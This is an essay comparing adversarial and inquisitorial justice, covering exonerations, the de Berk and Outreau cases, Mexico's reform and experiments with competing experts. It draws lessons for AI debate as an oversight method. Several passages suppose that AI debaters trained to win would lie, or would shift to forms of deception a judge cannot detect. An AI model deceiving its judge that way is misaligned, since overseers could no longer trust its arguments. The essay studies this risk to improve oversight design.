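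False confessions were often hard for the defence to challenge. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University lists 455 DNA exonerations, more than 100 of which involved a false confession. Nearly all these confessions contained details that prosecutors said only the criminal could have known. The police may have revealed such details during questioning, but without a full recording the defence could not prove who had mentioned them first.

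In a later article on these cases, Garrett writes that jurors "readily convicted" even when there was strong scientific evidence. In one 1997 death penalty case, the authorities refused to run DNA tests because they already had a confession, which was false.

Adversarial trials also failed to expose some lying witnesses. Sherman Townsend turned down a plea deal over a burglary in Minneapolis and was convicted in 1998. The people in the house could not identify the burglar, but a man from the neighbourhood said he was certain he had seen Townsend running away. Townsend later met the man in prison, and the man admitted that he had committed the burglary himself and had named Townsend to mislead the police.

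Two Pennsylvania juries convicted Subramanyam Vedam of the same murder, in 1983 and 1988. Decades later his lawyers found material that discredited a key witness, along with mistakes in the state's analysis of the victim's bullet wounds. The retrial had not exposed either problem.

### Sorting the failures

These cases went wrong in three ways. In some, both sides presented their case and the jury believed the wrong side. In others, the defence lacked the evidence or the skill to challenge the prosecution. And some defendants pleaded guilty, so there was no contest.

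Guilty pleas are the easiest to count because the court file records them. About 95 per cent of American felony convictions come from plea bargains, but only nine of Garrett's 200 exonerated people had pleaded guilty. Nationally, pleas accounted for 68 per cent of murder convictions and 84 per cent of rape convictions at about that time.

Innocent people may be more likely to insist on a trial, but the gap also reflects how seldom anyone re-examines a guilty plea. In Houston, the police laboratory kept testing seized substances after defendants had pleaded guilty to possessing drugs, and it found that scores of the samples contained no illegal drugs. These tests are largely why *Exonerations in 2015*, the Registry's report for that year, counts 65 exonerations of people who had pleaded guilty, 46 of them in drug cases. Few other kinds of guilty plea get an automatic check like this.

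Cases with an ill-equipped defence are harder to count. In the Registry's figures for 2024, officials hid evidence in 95 of the 147 exonerations, and the defence was inadequate in 48. Some cases are in both groups, so between 95 and 142 had one or both problems.

That leaves between 4 and 52 cases. Some of these may be guilty pleas, and the rest are trials in which a competent lawyer apparently had the evidence and lost anyway. So at most 35 per cent of the exonerations, and perhaps almost none, involved a fair contest that misled the jury. This upper limit is uncertain. It would be lower if officials hid evidence that nobody has found yet. But hidden evidence would not have changed every verdict, and in some cases the jury might have believed the wrong side even after seeing it.

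Developers of AI debate can require a debate on every training question, which would rule out anything like a guilty plea, and having the debaters share sources would prevent most concealment. But the wrong side could still persuade the judge after a full hearing.

### Were these cases ever really contested?

Defenders of adversarial procedure can reply that most wrongful convictions result from a lack of adversarial testing, and that the remedy is more of it. Much of the evidence supports them. The defence rarely challenged invalid science, and officials had hidden evidence from most of the people exonerated in 2024. Findley, who co-directed an innocence project in Wisconsin, cites a 1987 study of court-appointed lawyers in New York City, which found that they investigated 27 per cent of homicide cases, 12 per cent of other felonies and less than 8 per cent of misdemeanours. He concludes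 that the two sides are so unequal that "true adversary testing is virtually impossible".

But if every wrongful conviction counts as proof that the contest was inadequate, no mistake could count against testing evidence by contest. To test the reply fairly, researchers would have to define an adequate defence before looking at the verdict. They might require, for example, that the lawyer investigated, received all the important evidence, and had an expert if the prosecution had one. They could then compare error rates in trials that did and did not meet this standard. Exonerations alone don't allow this comparison, because they don't show how many correct convictions met the standard.

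Death sentences come closest to a test of how often contested trials convict innocent people. Almost all of them follow a jury trial, and Gross and colleagues note that these cases receive far more attention and money than others, both before and after conviction. They estimate that at least 4.1 per cent of people sentenced to death are innocent, and it is hard to blame these errors on evidence going completely untested. Weak defence lawyers or unusually difficult cases may still contribute, and the greatest scrutiny comes only after the trial.

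Adversarial procedure also creates some of the conditions that its defenders complain about. Underfunding defence lawyers is a political choice that a legislature could correct without changing the procedure, but the procedure itself gives a prosecutor who wants to win and controls the evidence a reason to hold some of it back. The law relies on that same prosecutor to hand it over. Milgrom and Roberts's argument that rivals will expose the truth fails here because the party that an error would hurt doesn't have the evidence. Police officers under a neutral magistrate might hide evidence too, so concealment doesn't by itself show that inquisitorial courts make fewer mistakes.

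Findley would keep the advocates. He proposes an optional procedure in which prosecution and defence lawyers would jointly guide a single investigation and then argue against each other over the results. This would give the defence access to the evidence, and someone would still have the job of doubting the prosecution's case.

A convicted person can contest the evidence again before professional judges. Garrett found written decisions on appeals and later challenges for 133 of his 200 cases. Eyewitnesses had identified 104 of these people, and 29 of them argued that the police had steered the witness. None won on that ground. Of the 20 who had falsely confessed, 10 challenged the confession directly, and all of them lost. In some cases the judges described the evidence of guilt as "overwhelming".

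Garrett also compared 121 of the exonerated people, none of them sentenced to death, with 121 others convicted of similar crimes in the same states and years. Before DNA results cleared the exonerated group, courts had reversed 9 per cent of their convictions, against 10 per cent in the comparison group. Judges were therefore no more likely to reverse the convictions of people who were certainly innocent than similar convictions in general. But American appeals deal mainly with whether a trial followed the rules, so this is better evidence about appeals than about contests over facts.

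### What exonerations leave out

Exonerations show which kinds of evidence were present when a court made a mistake, but not how much each kind raised the risk of one. Eyewitnesses were mistaken in 79 per cent of Garrett's cases, but eyewitnesses had also identified 76 per cent of the people in his comparison group for whom the decisions described the evidence. Rape trials usually depend on an identification, whether or not the accused is guilty, so the 79 per cent does not show that an identification made a conviction more likely to be wrong.

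Which wrongful convictions come to light also depends on the evidence available and who investigates. DNA tests help mainly in rape cases, and they accounted for only 13 per cent of death row exonerations up to early 2014. Innocence organisations and special units in prosecutors' offices took part in 63 per cent of the exonerations in 2024. When investigators discovered that one Houston narcotics officer had been dishonest, 17 exonerations followed in a single year. Courts often reopen cases because of proof of misconduct, so misconduct may be more common among exonerations than among wrongful convictions as a whole.

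Wrongful acquittals are almost entirely missing from this record. The US Constitution bars prosecutors from trying an acquitted person again for the same crime, so they have little reason to keep investigating. Nobody can say how often the courts are right overall without knowing how many guilty people they acquit.

Suppose two courts each try 1,000 people, of whom 900 are guilty and 100 are innocent.

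| | Cautious court | Strict court |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people convicted | 810 | 880 |
| Innocent people convicted | 35 | 50 |
| Share of convictions that are wrong | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Guilty people acquitted | 90 | 20 |
| Total errors | 125 | 70 |

The strict court convicts more innocent people but makes far fewer mistakes in total. Criminal courts deliberately favour the accused, so they might still prefer the cautious court's approach. Designers of AI debate would usually want to know the total number of mistakes, which can't be calculated from exonerations.

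The share of convictions that are wrongful also depends on whom the police arrest. Suppose only 20 in every 1,000 defendants before the cautious court were innocent, and it decided cases as before. It would convict 7 of them and 882 guilty people, so only 0.8 per cent of its convictions would be wrong, but its trials would be no better at separating the innocent from the guilty. A wrongful conviction rate of 4.1 per cent therefore reflects the police, the prosecutors and the trial together, and a country with a lower rate may have more careful detectives rather than better trials.

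## Do inquisitorial courts make fewer mistakes?

European countries have recorded far fewer exonerations than the United States, but the counts can't be compared directly, so they don't establish that neutral inquiry finds the truth more reliably than a contest does. Some of the best-documented European errors began when a neutral official settled on a theory too early.

### Langbein's case for German judges

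The best-known modern argument for neutral inquiry is about civil cases. In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), the legal historian John Langbein argued that American judges should gather the facts instead of lawyers, as German judges do.

Suppose two cars collide at a crossroads. One driver says she stopped at the stop sign, but a neighbour says she didn't. In Germany, the lawyers file written accounts of the facts and name their witnesses. The judge reads these, picks the point most likely to settle the case, and hears evidence on that first. The judge questions the neighbour, and the lawyers may then add questions. If something unexpected comes up, the judge can hold another hearing, so neither side gains much from surprising the other. German lawyers seldom talk to witnesses beforehand, so they have little opportunity to coach them.

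Langbein wanted to keep the advocates. German lawyers still argue about the law, suggest lines of inquiry and point out what the judge has missed. He relied on career incentives to keep judges careful. They must give written reasons, a higher court can re-examine the facts, and their promotion depends on the quality of their work.

Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied in 1988 with a call for "more details and fewer generalities". They objected that Langbein had praised German procedure in general terms, and stressed how hard it is to compare the accuracy, efficiency or fairness of two systems. One detail that matters is that German litigants have no equivalent of American discovery, so a judge may never learn that a company's files contain something worth asking about.

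*A Comparative Law Experiment* (Murray, 1998) describes a 1997 Harvard Law School seminar in which Murray's students tried the same crossroads accident case under both American and German rules, with the same people as witnesses and fact-finders. Murray warned that one simple case could not show that either procedure was better. The case was based on a real accident, and nobody knew for certain whether the driver had stopped, so there was no known correct verdict to compare the results with.

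### Counts from Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands

Lindemann and Lienau (2020), in *Mechanisms for Correcting Judicial Errors in Germany*, observe that German courts convict innocent people although prosecutors and judges have a duty to seek the truth, which might seem to protect even a badly defended suspect.

No one knows how often they do so, because Germany keeps no official statistics on successful retrials. In *Imprisoned But Innocent*, Leuschner, Dessecker and Rettenberger (2020) looked for everyone who had served a prison sentence and then won a retrial between 1990 and 2016. They found 31 people in 29 cases. False allegations were the most common cause of error.

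Researchers founded the European Registry of Exonerations in 2024, and it covers 20 countries. *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) reports that the registry contained 144 cases by May 2026, including 33 from Germany and 15 from the Netherlands. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) compares the Dutch cases with those in the American registry.

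| Contributing factor | United States (3,797 cases) | Europe (144 cases) | Netherlands (15 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | 65% | 33% | 27% |
| Official misconduct | 62% | 17% | 0% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 29% | 25% | 33% |
| Mistaken identification | 27% | 24% | 7% |
| False confession | 13% | 35% | 47% |

The table records less official misconduct and more false confessions in Europe, but both differences may be due to how the cases were researched. The European researchers usually cannot see court files, where evidence of misconduct would be, and Schneider and colleagues say their misconduct figure is almost certainly too low. They also point out that all the registry's founders specialise in false confessions and so may have heard about more of those cases.

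*Erreurs judiciaires en Suisse de 1995 à 2004* (Killias, Gilliéron and Dongois, 2007) is the main national study of Switzerland. Gilliéron later described Swiss wrongful convictions as "a problem of summary proceedings" in the title of her contribution to *An International Exploration of Wrongful Conviction* (2012), a University of Cincinnati Law Review symposium. In these proceedings, a prosecutor studies the file and issues a penal order, which becomes a conviction unless the accused objects in time. No court tests the evidence, as with an American guilty plea. The European registry has only a handful of Swiss cases, partly because journalists seldom report on minor offences.

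### Why these figures can't be set against American ones

The United States has about 11 recorded exonerations per million inhabitants, and Germany has about 0.4, a ratio of roughly 28 to 1. The United States also imprisons about eight times as many people per head, so it has many more convictions that could be wrong. Allowing for that reduces the ratio to about 3.5 to 1, and several other differences could account for the rest.

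The length of a prison sentence affects who keeps trying to overturn a conviction. People in the European registry spent an average of 6.4 years locked up, but courts took an average of 11.8 years to clear them, so many were already free when they were cleared. Someone who has served a short sentence has less reason to spend another five years on a retrial, and fewer lawyers will take an interest. The registries also contain different mixes of crimes. More than half the European cases involve homicide or attempted homicide, while the American registry also has many drug cases, including those from Houston.

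Appeals affect which mistakes the registries count. In the Netherlands, either side can have three new judges hear the whole case again, and the European registry leaves out any conviction that a court overturns on an ordinary appeal. American appeal courts seldom reconsider the facts, so a similar mistake might go uncorrected for years and then enter the American registry. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a real strength of European courts, their second chance to judge the evidence.

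Once a conviction is final, European courts are reluctant to reopen it. Germans file about 2,000 petitions to reopen cases each year, according to *Wrongful Convictions in Germany*, a review of five decades of research, but nobody has recorded how many succeed. German courts may judge how convincing new evidence is before agreeing to hear it, and Lindemann and Lienau report that critics blame this for many of the failed petitions. Verfassungsblog's *Die Kehrseite der Rechtskraft* (2025) uses the case of Manfred G. to show how hard it is to reopen a case. He was convicted of drowning an elderly woman in her bath and spent more than 13 years in prison before a court acquitted him in 2023, after new analysis suggested that her death was an accident.

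England and Wales have a commission that investigates old convictions and can send them back to the appeal courts. Of the 420 wrongful convictions in the registry for England and Wales, 260 were uncovered this way. A country without such a body would probably record far fewer wrongful convictions, even if its courts made as many mistakes.

The European total also mixes the two systems, because it includes Ireland, a common-law country, and Italy, which adopted a largely adversarial code in 1989. The registry has no Belgian cases, although researchers have found 28 exonerations in Belgium from between 1830 and 1963. The figures show that inquisitorial courts convict innocent people, but not whether they do so more or less often than adversarial courts.

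### Lucia de Berk

Lucia de Berk was a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. In September 2001 a baby died during one of her shifts. Some colleagues already thought she had been present at too many emergencies. The hospital searched its records for suspicious deaths and resuscitations, then called the police. In 2003 a court sentenced her to life in prison for four murders and three attempted murders. In 2004 an appeal court raised the total to seven murders and three attempts.

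At the first trial, the judges relied on a calculation by the statistician Henk Elffers. There had been 1,029 shifts on her ward during the period he studied, and she had worked 142 of them. Eight shifts had included a suspicious incident, and she had been on duty for all eight. If incidents fell on shifts at random, the chance of this was

(142/1029) × (141/1028) × … × (135/1022) ≈ 1 in 9 million.

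Elffers multiplied this chance by 27, the number of nurses, because the hospital might have noticed a similar pattern for any of them, which gave about 1 in 335,000. He did similar calculations for two wards at another hospital where de Berk had worked, multiplied the three results together, and got 1 in 342 million.

The last multiplication was a mistake. Suppose a nurse has worked on ten wards, and on each of them half of all nurses would see at least as many incidents by chance. Her record is perfectly ordinary, but multiplying the ten results gives about 1 in 1,000. The method makes any nurse look guilty if she changes wards often enough. The correct way to combine three results whose product is *P* is

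*P* × (1 + *L* + *L*²/2), where *L* = −ln *P*.

With *P* at 1 in 342 million, this gives about 1 in 1.6 million. That is still a tiny chance, so correcting the arithmetic would not have saved her.

The data were a worse problem, because the people who decided which incidents were suspicious knew that de Berk was the suspect and often knew whether she had been on duty. Some of the deaths had seemed natural until suspicion fell on her, and nobody had searched as hard for incidents on other nurses' shifts. Yet the ward had fewer deaths in the three years she worked there (six) than in the three years before she arrived (seven).

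The random model was also wrong. Nurses work different hours, care for different patients and differ in how readily they call a doctor, so some innocent nurses see many more emergencies than others. When the statisticians Richard Gill, Piet Groeneboom and Peter de Jong later allowed for these differences and used corrected data, the chance rose to a few per cent. Even a very small chance would not have been the probability that she was innocent, because nurses who murder their patients are also extremely rare.

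The appeal court said it did not rely on the calculation. It treated the strongest medical evidence as proof of two murders, then accepted weaker evidence for the other charges, partly because de Berk had been present each time. The same pattern of incidents therefore still counted against her.

Two outsiders uncovered the errors. Metta de Noo, a doctor whose sister-in-law was a senior paediatrician at the hospital, began to doubt the case and persuaded her brother, the philosopher of science Ton Derksen, to study it. Derksen's 2006 book traced how the list of incidents had come about. A new committee for reviewing closed cases took up the case, and the Dutch Supreme Court ordered a retrial in 2008. Experts now thought that the baby whom de Berk had supposedly poisoned with digoxin, a heart drug, could have died naturally. In 2010 a court acquitted de Berk, who had spent more than six years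 in prison.

English courts have made a similar mistake. In 1999, a jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons after an expert witness put the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million.

### Outreau

In 2001 several children in Outreau, a town in northern France, said that their parents and other adults had sexually abused them. The children's mother confessed and named more and more neighbours and other local people. The investigating judge, Fabrice Burgaud, who was in one of his first posts, treated her account and the children's as supporting each other. Some of the accused spent about three years in custody, and one died there.

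At the trial in 2004, the mother admitted that she had lied about most of them. The court acquitted seven people but convicted six others who also said they were innocent. An appeal court acquitted those six in 2005. None of the thirteen would count as an exoneree in the European registry, because they never had a final conviction.

A parliamentary inquiry criticised the power that one inexperienced judge had held, and in 2007 parliament voted to have panels of three judges lead such investigations. Successive governments postponed the change, and parliament eventually dropped it.

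### One theory, and nobody paid to attack it

In both cases, an official inquiry adopted a theory early and then gathered evidence that depended on it, which is the danger Fuller described. The hospital's list of incidents reflected its suspicion of de Berk, and the accusations at Outreau came from people the judge had already decided to believe.

The Dutch police made the same kind of mistake after a murder in a park in Schiedam in 2000. They got a false confession from a man through coercive questioning and stopped looking seriously at other explanations. Every court that heard the case convicted him. He spent four years in prison, until the real murderer confessed and his DNA matched samples from the scene.

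All these defendants had lawyers, but a defence lawyer in the Netherlands or France mostly has to ask officials to look into something, and they can refuse. Dutch judges also rely heavily on the written file and rarely question witnesses at the hearing, as Toglia and colleagues explain. A mistake in the file can therefore pass from one court to the next, even when new judges review the whole case. This reliance on the file also makes the Dutch cases a poor test of the active judge Damaška had in mind.

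A Dutch university programme called Project Reasonable Doubt shows what a motivated critic can add. In one of its cases, a court had convicted a man of murdering his neighbour, largely because investigators found his DNA under her fingernail. He said she had scratched him two weeks earlier, broken a gel nail and repaired it herself. Experts thought his DNA was unlikely to have lasted that long. The programme's researchers put donors' blood under the nails of four students, covered it with gel and removed the gel two weeks later. They found the donors' DNA in six of eight samples. The programme has examined about 60 cases since 2002. Courts have reopened three of them, and two ended in acquittal.

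American police also settle on theories too early, and many American defence lawyers never investigate. An adversarial system has an advantage only if the person assigned to attack the theory has the means to do so. The de Berk case suggests that AI debaters would also need access to the evidence behind a summary. An honest debater who saw only the hospital's table could have exposed the faulty multiplication, but not the incidents missing from the table. To find those, it would have needed the original records and an account of how the cases were chosen.

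### When Mexico changed its procedure

Since 1991, most Latin American countries have replaced inquisitorial criminal procedure with adversarial trials. Mexico amended its constitution in 2008 and gave its states eight years to make the change.

Under the old Mexican system, prosecutors ran the investigation and compiled the file, and judges often decided from the file without attending the hearings. Courts accepted confessions even when there were signs of violence. The reform introduced public oral trials and a separate judge to check that each arrest was lawful. It also barred confessions made without a defence lawyer present.

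Magaloni and Rodriguez (2020), in *Institutionalized Police Brutality*, used a 2016 government survey of 58,127 prisoners to measure the reform's effect on torture. They counted prisoners who said that the authorities had suffocated, burned, stabbed or crushed them, or given them electric shocks. In the areas they studied, 56 per cent of prisoners arrested before the reform reported such treatment, compared with 38 per cent of those arrested after it.

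Torture was already falling across the country, so the reform can't take credit for the whole drop. Because districts switched on different dates, Magaloni and Rodriguez could compare places that had changed with places that had not:

effect = (change in reformed districts) − (change in districts still waiting).

If reports of torture fell by 11 percentage points in the first group and by 6 in the second over the same period, the estimated effect of the reform would be 5 points. The researchers' actual estimates ranged from 4 to 6 points, depending on the size of the area they used for the comparison. When they repeated the analysis as if the reform had begun two, three or four years earlier, they found no significant effect, which suggests that their estimates don't just reflect an older trend.

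Prisoners may exaggerate how much they were tortured, and those still waiting for a verdict reported more torture than those already convicted. The survey also covered only people in prison. If the new judges released some detainees because the police had tortured them, the survey would miss those people and overstate the fall in torture. The reform also still lets the authorities hold suspects in organised crime cases for up to 80 days without charge.

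A later study found that the police had adapted. Magaloni and Salmón (2026), in *Fabricated justice*, used a 2021 survey of about 60,000 prisoners.

| Outcome | Before the reform | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner reported torture | 58% | −8.5 points |
| Judge present at the trial | 41% | +33 points |
| Drugs or guns used as evidence | 17% | +3 points |
| Conviction for drug trafficking | 22% | +2 points |

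Magaloni and Salmón interpret the last two rows as a sign that police officers now plant evidence instead of beating confessions out of suspects. The survey data don't show whether drugs were planted, so this reading depends on their interviews and fieldwork. One officer told them, "If you don't have evidence, you plant it." Salmón spent 18 months in prosecutors' offices in Mexico City and watched officers bring in planted evidence, which prosecutors knowingly certified. Mexico City isn't in the statistical comparison, because it introduced the reform by type of crime, but officers in Guadalajara and Monterrey also described planting evidence. The estimate for torture is less reliable than the earlier one, because the analysis also found a significant drop, of 4 points, when it was run with a false start date 24 months before the reform.

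The reform probably reduced torture, and fewer forced confessions should mean fewer false ones. But neither study measured how many of the convicted people were guilty, and an innocent person can be convicted on planted drugs as easily as on a forced confession. The studies also can't separate the effect of opposing advocates from the effects of the new judges and the ban on certain confessions, both of which an inquisitorial country could adopt. The old Mexican system, with its absent judges, was also very different from German or Dutch practice.

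Magaloni and Rodriguez cite Kronick and Hausman (2019), who found that similar reforms reduced arrests in Colombia and Venezuela, but that killings by the Venezuelan security forces rose.

Mexican officers learned which evidence the new judges would accept and produced more of it. Training could have a similar effect on AI debaters. A rule that stops one kind of deception may lead them to use another that the judge is less able to detect.

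### Proposals for mixing the two

Some American scholars have suggested an optional procedure for defendants who say they are innocent, in which both sides would give up some of their tactical advantages. Findley thinks these plans underestimate how strongly prosecutors come to believe in their own cases. In his version, the two sides would jointly guide one investigation, and the lawyers would belong to a single public office and take turns prosecuting and defending. Lawyers who have recently defended someone may be quicker to see flaws in the cases they prosecute.

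The Canadian law professor Kent Roach has argued that each tradition can borrow from the other. Adversarial countries can set up commissions with the power to investigate old convictions, as England did, and inquisitorial countries can give the defence more chances to challenge the official case. The Dutch moved in that direction after the Schiedam case by adding a "devil's advocate" to police investigations of serious crimes to argue against the main theory.

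A joint investigation also has risks. The two sides may come to share a theory, which would remove the main benefit of having opponents. A defence lawyer who helps direct the search may uncover evidence against the client and could no longer keep quiet about it. If the procedure is optional, jurors or judges may suspect anyone who refuses it. Lawyers who alternate between roles in one office may become reluctant to embarrass colleagues. Findley calls his proposal tentative and warns of unintended consequences.

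Damaška warned in 1997 that a mixed procedure could be worse at finding facts than either system it drew on, because rules that work in one system may depend on habits and institutions that the other lacks. Italy's experience partly supports his concern. Its 1989 code was meant to keep most of the investigators' file away from the trial judges. In 1992 the Constitutional Court let much of that material back in, and in 1999 parliament amended the constitution to protect the defendant's right to challenge evidence in court.

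## Can a lay judge tell which of two opposing experts is right?

Every court leaves some technical questions to people without technical training. For example, the judges at Lucia de Berk's first trial relied on a statistician's faulty calculation. Adversarial procedure lets the other side hire its own expert to point out such a mistake, but that helps only if the judge or jury can tell which expert to believe. In experiments, lay people have done this fairly well when the experts lost money by lying, or when they gave reasons on a question simple enough to follow. When neither condition held, a second expert added little.

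### What a novice can go by

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the problem in its best-known form. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two people claim expertise and contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject that is firm enough to settle the matter, and no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still justify trusting one more than the other:

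1. the arguments each gives, and their replies to each other
2. whether other experts agree
3. what people who assess experts think of them, including their degrees and other credentials
4. signs of interest or bias
5. their record on earlier questions

It is hard for a lay judge to use experts' arguments to decide which expert is right. Suppose two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed. A juror can check whether the bridge was closed for repairs the year before, but not how its steel cracks in cold weather. Goldman calls claims like the one about steel esoteric, and thinks they make up much of any expert's case. The juror also can't tell how strongly those claims support the expert's conclusion.

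Even if the juror can't check a single answer, an engineer who answers every point probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this difference as a reasonable but inconclusive sign. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

Counting the experts on each side works only if they think for themselves. Suppose an expert would call the bridge's design sound 80 per cent of the time if it was sound and 20 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Hearing that opinion should multiply the odds that the design was sound by

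0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

If an expert's testimony multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, a juror who began at even odds should become 80 per cent confident. A second expert who agrees, is equally good and works independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, which raises the juror's confidence to 94 per cent. If the second expert just repeats the first one's opinion, the juror should stay at 80 per cent. Goldman shows that the second opinion counts only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A novice often can't know whether the second expert meets this condition.

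Bias is sometimes easier to see. A 1999 study cited by Goldman found that 38 per cent of studies of new cancer drugs funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. But in a trial each side usually pays its own expert, so both experts have a reason to favour the side paying them.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day a century from now, but anyone there that day can see whether the prediction was right. An expert whose predictions keep coming true has earned some trust on questions that nobody else can check yet. Some philosophers reply that applying such tests well itself takes expertise.

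AI debate removes most of the cues that help a lay judge choose between experts, so the judge has to rely mainly on the arguments. Two copies of one model have the same training, the same track record and the same reward for winning, and a third copy's agreement would add little because it is not independent.

### Two advisers and a maths problem

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested how well people choose between informed advisers with opposite interests. They used maths problems from an American college entrance test, so each had a correct answer. Their 324 participants were adults taking undergraduate classes. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two possible answers to each problem. They won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a problem blank. A control group worked alone.

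In the other groups, the experimenters picked two participants for each problem, showed them the correct answer, and had each recommend an answer to the rest. One of these experts earned 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. The other had the opposite incentive. The listeners knew that one expert was on their side and one was against them, but not which was which. Both experts were free to lie.

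Some groups heard only the two recommendations. For others, the experimenters fined the experts for lying, or checked the recommendations and replaced any false ones with the correct answer. In another version, the experts had to give reasons, and each had three turns to argue and reply before the listeners read a transcript.

| Condition | Gain in chance of a correct answer, compared with working alone | 95% interval |
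|---|---|---|
| Two recommendations only | 14 points | −0.3 to 28 |
| 50% chance that the experimenter corrects lies | 23 points | 8 to 39 |
| Experts exchange reasons | 44 points | 33 to 56 |
| $1 penalty for each lie | 51 points | 43 to 60 |
| $15 penalty for each lie | 56 points | 50 to 63 |

The abstract presents competition by itself more favorably than the main results do. According to the abstract, competition brings out enough truth for jurors to improve their decisions. But the main analysis tested this in four ways and found a significant benefit in one, and the discussion of those results acknowledges that competition by itself "tends not to help".

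The more favourable reading depends on cases in the bare-competition group where the expert who was paid to mislead told the truth anyway, so both experts recommended the correct answer. Listeners who heard two true recommendations were 37 points more likely to be right. They seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed were telling the truth, which was safe because both experts lied on only two occasions. There was no significant gain when the recommendations conflicted.

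The $1 penalty worked much better than self-interest would predict. The misleading expert gained $1 for each listener turned from the right answer to the wrong one, because a 50-cent loss became a 50-cent gain. With the usual 11 listeners, lying was still profitable if it fooled more than one of them. Yet the penalty raised the experts' chance of telling the truth by 41 percentage points, and a $15 penalty had no significantly larger effect. Perhaps a rule against lying reminds people that they dislike lying. A system trained only to win would not have that dislike, so designers of AI debate shouldn't expect such a small penalty to be enough.

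The condition with an exchange of reasons is the closest to AI debate. The helpful expert always told the truth and the other always lied, so the listeners faced a contradiction every time. They still did far better than people who worked alone. Cheap-talk theory predicts no gain from bare claims, but a reason can give the listener something to check. For example, an expert who points out that the answer must be an even number makes part of the problem easy.

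### Weak judges and hard problems

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experiments to ask who benefited. They split the participants at the median score on the maths section of the entrance test, and called a problem difficult if fewer than half the control group solved it. The figures below are estimated average winnings per problem, out of a possible 50 cents.

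| Condition | Weaker participants | Stronger participants | Difficult problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9¢ | 16¢ | 2¢ | 29¢ |
| Two recommendations only | 7¢ | 19¢ | 13¢ | 25¢ |
| Experts exchange reasons | 27¢ | 34¢ | 12¢ | 45¢ |
| $1 penalty | 28¢ | 32¢ | 36¢ | 44¢ |
| $15 penalty | 35¢ | 36¢ | 40¢ | 53¢ |

(One estimate exceeds 50 cents because it comes from a statistical model.)

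Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that penalties and reasons both closed the gap in winnings between weaker and stronger participants. The evidence is better for penalties. With a $15 penalty, the gap was 1 cent. With reasons, it was 7 cents, the same as when people worked alone, and it was no longer statistically significant only because the estimate was less precise. Reasons clearly helped weaker participants, who won three times as much as they did alone, but seem to have helped stronger participants by about the same amount.

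The results for difficult problems matter more to AI debate, because people would use it on questions they can't answer themselves. On easy problems, reading the experts' reasons raised winnings from 29 to 45 cents. On difficult ones, participants who read the reasons won 12 cents, no more than those who saw only the two recommendations. If they answered every problem, winning 12 cents means they got about 62 per cent right. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments were too hard to follow, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying.

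The $1 penalty did much better on difficult problems, at 36 cents, because it changed what the experts recommended without requiring listeners to follow any mathematics. But the experimenters could impose it only because they already knew the correct answers. In AI debate, the judge would have to recognise a lie in order to penalise it.

The experts were also students, and each had three turns and a short list of ready-made reasons, which they could replace with their own. A more skilled explainer might have broken the difficult problems into steps the listeners could follow.

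### When the second adviser made no difference

In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) found almost no benefit from a second adviser, even though listeners knew what each adviser wanted. Their experiment involved 192 students from the University of Trento, in groups of three, over 30 rounds.

In each round, a computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero. The decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. Two senders could see the number. One gained 800 points whenever the decision-maker chose "positive", and the other whenever the choice was "negative". A sender could report a false number, but lost about 8.3 points for each unit of exaggeration. In half the sessions, only one sender could report.

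Decision-makers were right 72.2 per cent of the time with one sender and 74.0 per cent with two. The second sender did not significantly raise the decision-makers' earnings, but each group's spending on lying rose from 86 to 182 points a round. Albertazzi and colleagues regard this as partial support for Tullock's complaint that adversarial courts waste money on misleading evidence.

In theory, decision-makers could have been right every time, even with a single sender, by accepting "positive" only from a sender who reported at least 96. A sender with a negative number would have to lie by more than 96 units to report that much, and would lose more than the 800 points the lie could win. A sender with a positive number could exaggerate that far and still gain. Nobody in the experiment followed so strict a rule, and real jurors probably wouldn't either.

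Decision-makers were right 95 per cent of the time when both senders reported the same sign, but only 49 per cent when the reports conflicted, which is no better than tossing a coin. The overall average of 74 per cent implies that the reports conflicted in a little under half the rounds.

In both experiments, bare recommendations were informative when rivals agreed and nearly useless when they flatly contradicted each other. Albertazzi and colleagues did not let the senders give reasons, so their result is not evidence against the gain that Boudreau and McCubbins found from reasons. In a trial where each side has hired an expert to disagree, or an AI debate with assigned sides, the judge always faces a contradiction and has to rely on the explanations.

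According to the review by Albertazzi and colleagues, some earlier experiments found that a second adviser improved decisions and others found that it didn't. In one experiment, the advisers could hide information but not lie. Competition made them disclose significantly more and left the decision-makers better off, roughly as Milgrom and Roberts predicted.

### Jurors who hear a second expert

Real expert evidence is longer and messier than a recommendation of answer A or B. In a 2008 experiment, the psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether a second expert helps jurors recognise bad science. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert described research that was either sound or flawed. Some read no other expert testimony. Others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version explained what was wrong with the first expert's methods.

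Jurors who read testimony from the prosecution's opposing expert became more sceptical of expert testimony in general. They convicted more often whether or not the defence research was sound, and whether or not the opposing expert had discussed its methods. Courts hope that an opposing expert will weaken flawed research more than sound research, but this one apparently countered both equally well.

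Other research suggests why the criticism made so little difference. In 2009, Bradley McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriella Núñez found that people eligible for jury service rated a study lower if it lacked a control group, but not if its results had an obvious rival explanation or if the experimenter knew what results were expected. Jurors may not realise how damaging such flaws are even when somebody mentions them.

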